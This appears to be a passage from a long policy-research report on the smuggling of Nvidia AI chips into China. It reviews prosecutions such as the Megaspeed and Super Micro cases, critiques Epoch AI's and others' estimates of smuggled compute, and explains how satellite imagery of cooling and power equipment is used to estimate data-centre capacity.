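A later report, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026), says Reuters obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and found about $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware. This is almost three times the value of the known imports, but the total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead. The records don't show that any hardware went to China or who used the computing power. On 23 November 2026, the US put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist along with Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that appears in many of the contracts. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips.

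The other report, by the technology news site The Information, makes the largest claim. Two unnamed people who know Alice Huang told the site that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The implied price of about $31,000 per chip is plausible, but the claim otherwise rests on those two people. It's unclear how many of these chips are also counted among Megaspeed's, and a separate account gives the same $7.5 billion figure for Blackwell chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The December indictment neither names Alice Huang nor accuses her of wrongdoing, though it mentions an "Owner-1" who seems to match her description.

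### The Taiwanese charges

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to Chinese customers. The nine include Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager surnamed Zhang, whom prosecutors call the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. In most of the other cases, Nvidia is several steps away from the smugglers.

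The prosecutors' figures give a rare view of how often one group succeeded. Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China. The group sent 64 through Japan, where problems with the documents led to the interception of 56, and only eight got through, according to Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*. These figures imply that all 66 servers sent by other routes arrived.

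The alleged scheme involved about 1,000 chips, assuming the usual eight per server. The B300 went on sale in 2025, so the Keelung prosecutors brought charges within two years of the earliest possible sale, faster than American prosecutors did in the Super Micro case.

### Smaller American cases

EconoTimes counts five US prosecutions over Nvidia equipment bound for China, including the Super Micro case, with 14 defendants in total. Some have ended in guilty pleas or judgments. In one of the five, a judge excluded key evidence.

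The Florida case is typical of the smaller ones. Prosecutors say that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li set up a Tampa property company as a front for buying Nvidia chips, and that it never completed a property deal. According to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s went to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. An A100 is less than a third as fast as an H100, so the chips that got through amount to roughly 125 H100e, a negligible quantity for a serious AI laboratory.

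In a Los Angeles case, shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, with paperwork that appeared valid. Neither destination required a licence at the time, so export officials had little reason to stop the shipments. Prosecutors in Houston allege that a US warehouse relabelled Nvidia goods under an invented brand.

Another group apparently failed to obtain the servers it ordered. In May 2023, according to prosecutors, Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive in New York, started a group chat with two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English, about buying servers for China. That October, English ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence. The deal collapsed because of one company's compliance checks, and so did an order for another 500. The authorities acted against the three men in March 2026, almost three years after the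 chat began.

Their messages make up much of the evidence, and the court records include screenshots of one exchange. When Kelly drafted a pitch to find new partners, Zheng told him to remove every reference to China. Kelly replied that they had already shared the details with other people, and Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

### Cases that began with a document

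Some cases come to light through commercial documents, without any police work. Journalists saw invoices for about 300 servers with banned chips, worth $92 million, that Super Micro and Dell had supposedly supplied to Sharetronic, a Chinese data-centre company. Tom's Hardware thinks it unlikely that these were stock bought before the 2022 controls. Dell says it has no record of the alleged sales.

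In another case, a borrower in Shanghai used a system of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. Once the system had been found, its manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced it to a customer in Malaysia, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). Chinese financing documents also describe Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, as renting banned servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

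Documents like these are hard to dismiss, since lenders and auditors rely on them and they weren't written for journalists. But they don't confirm that a company has the equipment they list. A borrower who wants a bigger loan has a motive to exaggerate, and an invoice doesn't prove delivery.

Governments in Southeast Asia have opened cases too. Singapore investigated a suspected fraud involving servers in early 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the minister responsible, K. Shanmugam, would say only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips". Prosecutors there accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. In November 2026, as Malaysia and Singapore stepped up their investigations, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, seven times as many as in the Taiwanese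 case.

Grunewald sees a common pattern in most of these cases, in which a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has any clear use for. The pattern fits a property firm without a property deal and a Bangkok company whose servers would need a large part of Thailand's data-centre capacity. This is probably the most practical lesson from the cases, because a seller can check for the pattern before shipping the chips.

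### Jensen Huang changes his position

For years Nvidia's chief executive said there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, and he was still saying so in May 2025, the month investigators asked for the Megaspeed records. A year later, however, an Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that the company's checks had helped to prosecute would-be smugglers, and called diversion "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia does not service diverted systems.

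Huang went further on 3 December 2026, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he admitted that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also described new compliance posts and Fleet Intelligence, a technology meant to help detect smuggling.

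Huang did not concede fault. He told the committee he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public, he replied that his earlier statements were not lies and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. The superseding indictment came out five days later. Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

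Huang's defence is about what Nvidia believed, so it can be true even if every allegation in this section is true. It is fairly persuasive where Nvidia sold to a server maker, which sold to a company in Bangkok, which sold to someone in China. Huang told the senators that leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", and much of the Super Micro case fits that description.

It is less persuasive for Megaspeed, because Nvidia had made the company an official cloud partner, a status it still held in November 2026, and had inspected its data centres closely enough to become suspicious. If Taiwanese prosecutors are right about the manager, somebody inside Nvidia did know, even if the company as a whole did not.

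### Which smugglers get caught

The evidence on individual cases is often very good. Messages that people wrote at the time, before they had lawyers, are better evidence than most of what researchers in this field have. On Megaspeed, customs entries, leaked contracts, statements by data-centre operators and now an indictment support the same conclusion. These sources are less independent than they look, because many published accounts retell the same few investigations by Bloomberg, Reuters and the New York Times. I would be surprised if the main allegations in the Super Micro case were baseless, because one of the three original defendants has admitted his part.

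Courts have tested little of this evidence, however. When defendants plead guilty or remain fugitives, prosecutors don't have to prove their case at trial. The Florida, Houston and Los Angeles files therefore contain mostly the government's version of events. Court review can weaken that version, as it did in one of the five cases, where a judge excluded key evidence.

The bigger problem is that the known cases are not a fair sample. Investigators find smugglers who order from companies with compliance departments, discuss the plan in writing, or place implausibly large orders. Chips that change hands several times are also easier to find, because each resale or loan creates another record. A careful buyer who gets 50 servers through one trusted contact, installs them and never borrows against them leaves almost no evidence, and nobody knows how common such buyers are.

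Failed attempts are also easier to find than successful ones. Accounts of smuggling include the 1,250 servers that Kelly's group tried to buy, the 56 that never got past Japan and the 50 H200s in Florida, but apparently none of these reached China. The Taiwanese figures describe one group that prosecutors caught, so they don't show that smugglers in general succeed 57% of the time.

Prosecutions also lag behind the smuggling itself. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates who handles such investigations, told Gerut that most take years to develop, so those now under way may not produce charges for several more. The prosecutions of 2026 therefore mostly concern smuggling between 2023 and 2025, under different rules and partly with older chips. Congress has given BIS extra money for enforcement, so a rise in cases may reflect more investigators rather than more smuggling.

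Adding the known cases together would not produce a reliable total. The sum would be too low because it would omit undetected smuggling, but it could also count some chips twice, because prosecutors say part of the Super Micro scheme served Megaspeed. Penalties are also a poor measure of chip smuggling. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026, but most of that came from Applied Materials, which sells chipmaking equipment, and Cadence, which sells chip-design technology. Epoch AI cites the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as evidence of large-scale diversion, but its national estimate has to allow for chips that no prosecutor or journalist has found.

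## Statistical estimates of how many chips are smuggled

Researchers have to estimate total smuggling from incomplete evidence. One way is to add up the alleged cases, subtract those that are probably false and scale up the rest to account for undetected cases. Dealers in China openly sell restricted chips, so another way is to multiply the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) uses both methods and averages the results. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

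The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, or about as much as xAI had. Chinese companies lawfully owned 1.16 million H100e, so at the median, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all the computing power in China. The share would be a fifth at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top.

Nobody knows any of the inputs exactly, so the main estimates all use Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws behind Epoch AI's ownership figures. This is a sound way to combine uncertainties, but it adds no information, so if the input ranges are guesses, the resulting interval is still based on guesses.

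### From alleged cases to a total

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list covers twelve alleged smugglers or companies and totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the total. Aperia, the Singapore cloud company, accounts for 10,000. The other nine range from a case involving about 5,600 H100s to one involving a college student with six chips.

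Even these figures are partly estimates. The Super Micro indictment gives a value of $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts into about 80,000 chips, or $31,000 each. Epoch assumes that half were B200s, a Blackwell model about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and counts the rest as one H100e each, for a total of 40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 = 140,000 H100e. If all the chips had been H100s, the total would be 80,000 H100e.

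A simplified version of the next step looks like this:

smuggled total = alleged total × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

Epoch AI's median for accuracy is 80%, which reduces the 282,000 to about 226,000. The result then depends on the last term, the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million |
| 25% | 900,000 |
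| 80% | 280,000 |

The detection rate affects the estimate far more than any other input. Varying it across its range, from 10% to 80%, changes the estimate eightfold, while varying accuracy across its range, from 61% to 94%, changes it by about half. Lowering the detection rate from 25% to 10% adds 1.4 million, but raising it to 80% removes only 600,000. This asymmetry is the main reason the published interval extends much further above the median than below it.

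Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose a median of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smugglers leave financial records, and catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. It gives the range as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. Using 60% instead of 80% in the simplified calculation would change only the low end, to 376,000.

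There are reasons to think 25% is too high. A tax authority can demand records from the people it suspects, but BIS can do little inside China and has few staff nearby. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Public records alone reveal almost none of the smuggling. The chips and shipments that *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) traced through trade and procurement documents were worth about $15 million, roughly a thousandth of the $14 billion or so that Epoch AI's median implies at $31,000 per chip.

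The 25% detection rate may also be too low. At that rate, the simplified sum implies about 680,000 H100e of undetected smuggling, or nearly five more schemes the size of Super Micro's. It's hard to believe that so many went unnoticed. It's easier to believe that investigators missed 340 deals of 2,000 H100s each, which would add up to the same amount. Large and small schemes probably have very different detection rates, which a single rate hides. If investigators had found half the volume of schemes as large as the top two but only a tenth of the rest, the total would be about 640,000 H100e. An estimate near Epoch AI's therefore doesn't depend much on the 25% rate being right.

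The full model's median for diversion is 530,000, well below the 900,000 in the table, because Epoch AI also discounts individual cases before scaling up. For Super Micro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. The March indictment quantifies only $510 million worth, shipped in April and May 2025, but also alleges that most of the servers went to China. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips. Taking the midpoint of each range lowers the alleged total to about 190,000 H100e, and the same calculation at 25% detection then gives 610,000. Discounts on the smaller cases and how the model distributes probability within each range presumably account for the rest of the difference.

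### Counting the dealers

Selling restricted American chips is not a crime in China, so dealers advertise them and researchers can count the listings. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese websites: Baidu Tieba, a forum that people use as an informal market, and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. They found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or roughly 100,000 chips on offer in December 2024.

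This number is weak, as they acknowledge. Only some listings, all on Baidu Tieba, gave a quantity. Some listings were probably fake, and a buyer who wants thousands of chips is unlikely to look for them on a forum. The search is much better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

Grunewald and Fist base their estimate on the number of dealers instead of listings. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found about 70 distributors advertising restricted chips, and its reporters had contacted 25 of them. Allowing for roughly half or double that number gives a range of 38 to 150 dealers. They assume each dealer sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Because the ranges are so wide, the natural midpoint of each is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the lowest value times the highest. This gives 75 dealers each selling 130 chips a month, or about 118,000 chips a year in total.

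The monthly volume per dealer is the questionable part of the estimate. Grunewald and Fist calculate that press reports imply that the average dealer sells about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips a year. They estimate much higher sales because reporters also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and dealers who described orders of several hundred as normal. They are probably right that a few big dealers make most of the sales, but most of the estimate therefore comes from a judgement about uncounted sales.

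Their model also includes a second route, in which small cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips directly and send most of them to China, keeping some to look legitimate. They assume there are one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They give a 75% probability that dealers are the only major route, 20% that both routes are in use, and 5% that this whole account is wrong. Their median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

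Epoch AI's resale estimate adopts the dealer half of this model. It uses the same number of dealers for 2024 and a wider range, 20 to 200, for 2025, when fewer journalists counted dealers. It also uses the same volume range but raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the US had blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one dealer, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI then scales the total up because it thinks about 18% of smuggled chips go straight to the company that ordered them, without passing through a dealer.

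Epoch AI's simulation varies each dealer's sales around a market-wide level that also varies, a choice that greatly affects the width of the interval. Drawing each dealer's sales separately would make the interval far too narrow, because high and low draws would cancel out, while applying one draw to every dealer would make it unrealistically wide. The resulting resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

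### Averaging the two

Every smuggled chip has to leave lawful trade and then reach someone in China, so the diversion and resale estimates should agree, and they do overlap a great deal. Epoch AI combines them by repeatedly drawing a value from each and taking a weighted average, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain actual quantities.

Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the diversion figure of 530,000. Both simulations occasionally produce very large totals. Averaging one of these with an ordinary result still gives a large total, so more of the combined results are high.

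Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either of the original lower bounds, 180,000 and 230,000. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated and so tend to offset each other, but the methods aren't fully independent because both draw on some of the same news investigations. A reader might instead think that one method is wrong without knowing which, in which case each run should pick one of the two at random. That would give an interval from about 200,000 to about 2 million, which seems to represent the uncertainty more fairly.

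Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, but these are not separate measurements. For 2024, it divided the annual total among the quarters in proportion to H100 production in the preceding quarter, so the rise during that year reflects Nvidia's output, not observed growth in smuggling.

### Three estimates with the same ancestor

Another estimate comes from the newsletter ChinaTalk, whose analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to add up all the computing power available to China. Epoch AI sets the three side by side:

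| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Both years, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | no estimate | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | taken from Grunewald and Fist | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

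The estimates differ less in chip counts than in H100e totals, mostly because they make different assumptions about which models smugglers prefer. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while Grunewald and Fist assume 67% and include more of the slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

The three research teams' estimates are similar but not independent. ChinaTalk uses Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure and adds a simulation for 2025 that resembles theirs. Epoch AI takes its range for the number of dealers from Grunewald and Fist, and its range for sales per dealer, 204 to 12,000 chips a year, is their monthly range multiplied by twelve. All three teams also rely largely on the same handful of press investigations. If Grunewald and Fist were wrong about how much a typical dealer sells,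 the other two estimates contain at least part of the same error. The new part of Epoch AI's work is its diversion estimate, which doesn't use the dealer counts.

ChinaTalk's arithmetic also has problems. It counts 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100e, although some were A100s; Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk also gets its overall interval by adding the low ends for the two years and adding the high ends, which makes the interval too wide unless the errors for the two years always go in the same direction.

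Zakaria is open about how unstable the result is. Before the Super Micro charges in March 2026, his simulation gave 240,000 H100e for 2025. Afterwards it gave 312,000, an increase of 30% from a single case. (Epoch AI dates the ChinaTalk estimate to April 2025, but this shows it must be about a year younger.)

Nick Corvino, another ChinaTalk writer, separately estimated China's computing power from what the country's AI models would need, and got almost the same total as Zakaria, about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement is very weak evidence about how many chips are smuggled, because smuggled chips make up only 452,000 H100e of the total. Doubling them would raise the total by just 16%, much less than the uncertainty about how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

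An earlier forecast gives some idea of how far off this kind of model can be. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, introduced the split between small shell companies and large cloud fronts that Grunewald and Fist later used. They estimated that, without new countermeasures, smugglers trying to operate at large scale could move 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000, about fifty times the forecast and above the top of the interval.

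The forecast dates from early October 2023, before the US ban on the A800 and H800 gave Chinese buyers much more reason to smuggle. Allen, in written testimony to a congressional committee, says there is no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before that month, but that industry sources told him large H100 operations were under way by early 2024. The inputs therefore changed for good reason, but even the forecast's very wide interval did not allow for a change in the trade itself. Estimates that assume 2025's dealers resemble 2024's could have the same problem.

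### Did Epoch AI count some chips twice?

Super Micro and Megaspeed make up nearly all of the alleged total, so the total depends heavily on whether they are separate cases. Epoch AI treated them as separate because the pass-through company in the Super Micro indictment appeared not to be Megaspeed, and because press reports named Megaspeed's suppliers as Nvidia and the server maker Aivres.

The December 2026 indictment doesn't affect the first reason but undermines the second, because the Justice Department now alleges that the Super Micro defendants acted partly for Megaspeed and its customers. The largest order in Inquisitr's summary, allegedly meant to go through a Japanese company, was for more than 1,000 servers, or about 8,000 chips.

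A chip is counted twice only if it is among both the $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to the pass-through company and the 50,000 chips that Megaspeed imported and Nvidia's auditors couldn't find. The Japanese order may be in neither group. If it is in both, and the chips were Blackwells, Epoch AI's total for alleged smuggling is about 20,000 H100e (7%) too high. If it is in neither and the servers reached China, the total is too low by the same amount. Either error is much smaller than the uncertainty about how much smuggling is detected.

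In the worst case, all of Megaspeed's missing chips would also be in the Super Micro total, and removing the duplicates would reduce the discounted sum from 610,000 to about 430,000. Nothing in the charges suggests an overlap this large. Megaspeed's imports appear in Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, while the pass-through company was reportedly in Bangkok.

Nvidia's later statement that it had found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips is a better reason to consider the lower figure. If that is true, few or none of the 50,000 went to China, and the same subtraction applies. Epoch AI wrote before most of Nvidia's explanations came out, but its range for Megaspeed starts at zero, so it had already given this possibility some weight.

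The possible link between the cases also makes the detection rate harder to estimate. If Super Micro's co-founder and Megaspeed's backers belonged to one network, that network accounts for most of the known smuggling, and a single large find is a poor basis for estimating how many others there are.

### Other evidence since April 2026

Some newer reporting suggests a higher total. Grunewald cites The Information's report that about 240,000 banned chips were moved into China, which is more than the total on Epoch AI's list and about half of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 for 2024 and 2025. If the report is right and most of those shipments took place by the end of 2025, either smuggling exceeded the median estimate or much more than a quarter of it has now come to light. It is unclear how much the 240,000 overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases, so adding that figure to the list could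 count some chips twice, whereas adding the chips in the December indictment probably would not.

Trade data provides the most independent check because it doesn't rely on journalists' sources. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian server records. At $31,000 to $37,500 per chip, that would be 85,000 to 100,000 chips, or around a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate. That share seems about right for one of several routes, which also run through Thailand, Japan and Taiwan. The gap doesn't confirm the median, since it may have innocent causes and nobody knows Malaysia's share of the trade. But if the gap does consist of smuggled chips, totals in the low tens of thousands are very hard to defend.

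Nvidia has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate for the world market, since 3% of the world's computing power is not much. It is wrong about China, unless the true figure is well below the bottom of the interval. More recently, in November 2026, Grunewald judged that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute".

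All these totals stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI declined to predict later smuggling, noting that authorities had disrupted several large networks and that the US had loosened its controls on paper, which could reduce demand for smuggled chips. The looser rules have probably made little difference so far. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November 2026, compared with the 280,000 chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

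## Satellite images, power and heat: finding data centres from outside

Whether AI chips were obtained legally or illegally, they draw a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the building has to remove. Analysts who can't enter a data centre therefore estimate its power supply and cooling from outside, and use those estimates to judge how many chips it holds.

The last step is a division. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but a server also needs processors, memory and fans, which bring the rating to about 1.28 kW per chip. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that working servers draw about 80% of their rating, or roughly 1 kW per chip, and that cooling adds about 60%. The total is 1.6 kW per chip, so for a site that can draw 100 MW:

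maximum number of chips = 100,000 kW ÷ 1.6 kW = 62,500 H100s

This is an upper limit because some racks may be empty or hold ordinary servers. The limit could also be higher, since cooling can add as little as 30% to the servers' power use, which would let the same site run 77,000 H100s. Nvidia's most efficient Blackwell servers need only about half as much power per H100e, so estimating the limit also requires knowing the server model.

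By the same arithmetic, if the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved into China were all H100s, running them would take about a gigawatt of power.

### What analysts look for

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten metres per pixel, show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel.

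Analysts usually have a lead before they search the map. Epoch AI usually begins with a news report, a company announcement or an existing database. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers found them by looking for buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Cooling equipment is the most informative feature, because companies install enough of it to remove the heat they expect. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

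IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 for a hyperscaler, or 1.4 for most other operators, gives the peak demand of the whole site.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to almost exactly the same figure.

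Most estimates are less precise. In theory, real capacity could be half or double what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, and it thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it also used those comparison figures to tune the model, so errors at other sites may be larger. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors still. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

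Documents help catch such mistakes. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits show the number of generators and their power. Backup power often matches a site's peak demand, though less and less so at the largest sites. In many countries such permits aren't online. Utilities also publish useful figures. In Memphis, the local utility disclosed that one substation at xAI's first Colossus data centre would supply 150 MW. A second new substation looked about the same size in satellite images, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later confirmed that xAI had requested that amount. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

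Cooling equipment and permits show how much power a site could use, and thermal images help to show whether it is running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a case study by SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, reports that a 50 MW building was not operating in March 2026, although its reported start date was October 2025. SatVu offers thermal satellite images at a resolution of 3.5 metres, by day and night, according to DataCentreNews UK. Images at that resolution can pick out a warm building but are too coarse for counting the fans on a chiller.

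### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch AI's method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The images show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough rooftop cooling equipment for 286 MW of IT power.

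Three of the four appeared to be running by August 2026. In some images the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant they were turning. One building had what looked like water vapour above its towers, and another had cars parked in front.

The images don't show chips, so the rest of the calculation depends on assumptions. Huawei's documents say the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which suggests that much of it is for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district, which leaves 170 MW for the three running buildings. Cottier and Bye assumed the racks held the models Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, for a total of 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

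Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 1.1 million H100e, so Horinger has about 7% as much computing power. Even if the Colossus figure is exact, the interval for Horinger gives a range of 3% to 13%. An error of that size would not come close to changing the main conclusion, at least if the assumptions about the chips are right.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips. The site has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing power, entirely because Huawei's chips do less with each watt. If the same three buildings held Nvidia chips like those in Colossus 2, 170 MW would be enough for about 200,000 H100e, well above the top of the published interval. The two cases would look the same in satellite images. Assuming Ascend chips is reasonable at Huawei's own campus, but it would be much riskier at a site whose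 operator might be buying smuggled Nvidia servers.

Cottier and Bye point out that the number of chips they estimate would be 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold, which seems plausible. This is a weak check, because the sales figures are also Epoch AI's estimates and were used to infer which chips were in the racks.

The images also help with forecasting. In August 2026 only one more building was under construction at Horinger. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028, because earlier buildings took about two years to go from the first work on the shell to nearly full capacity. A government watching such a site would therefore have plenty of warning before its capacity grew.

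### Checking the images against company figures

The Colossus 2 data centre is a good test of estimates from satellite images because its owner, SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI), has had to disclose what is inside. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares images of the site with the S-1, the document SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public. In September 2025 the images showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. According to the filing, the first group of about 110,000 processors uses about 210 MW. By June 2026 the visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. The filing's figures imply 946 MW, so the estimates from the images were 5% to 10% too low.

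Satellite images had already cast doubt on a more optimistic claim about the site's capacity. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that they showed only 350 MW of cooling. The filing supports the images. According to Epoch AI's dating, only the first group of processors was running that month, and a second group, of 220 MW, was running by April.

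Estimates for the first Colossus were less precise. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

Images can also correct a company's account of its progress. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the images are better evidence of when the site could start using chips.

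Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about a data centre's power use or the number and type of its chips. The comparisons at Omaha and Colossus 2 suggest that they were too pessimistic about power, but they still seem to be right about chips. At Colossus 2, the number and type of processors came from the filing. The images also don't show who uses the chips. Anthropic and the software company Cursor are publicly known to use the site only because their deals were announced.

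Epoch AI has no such disclosure for most sites, so it infers the chips there from its ownership estimates. Its ownership estimates for xAI are based partly on data-centre capacity, so agreement between the ownership and data-centre figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Sites nobody has declared

Many data centres are missing from public databases even though nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The missing sites include many below 100 MW.

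Researchers studying how to verify AI treaties have considered owners who do want to hide their data centres. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggested using visible and infrared images and energy data to find undeclared data centres. They cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that satellite monitoring could be ready within a year, but that it probably couldn't distinguish AI data centres from others. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, thought images were most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

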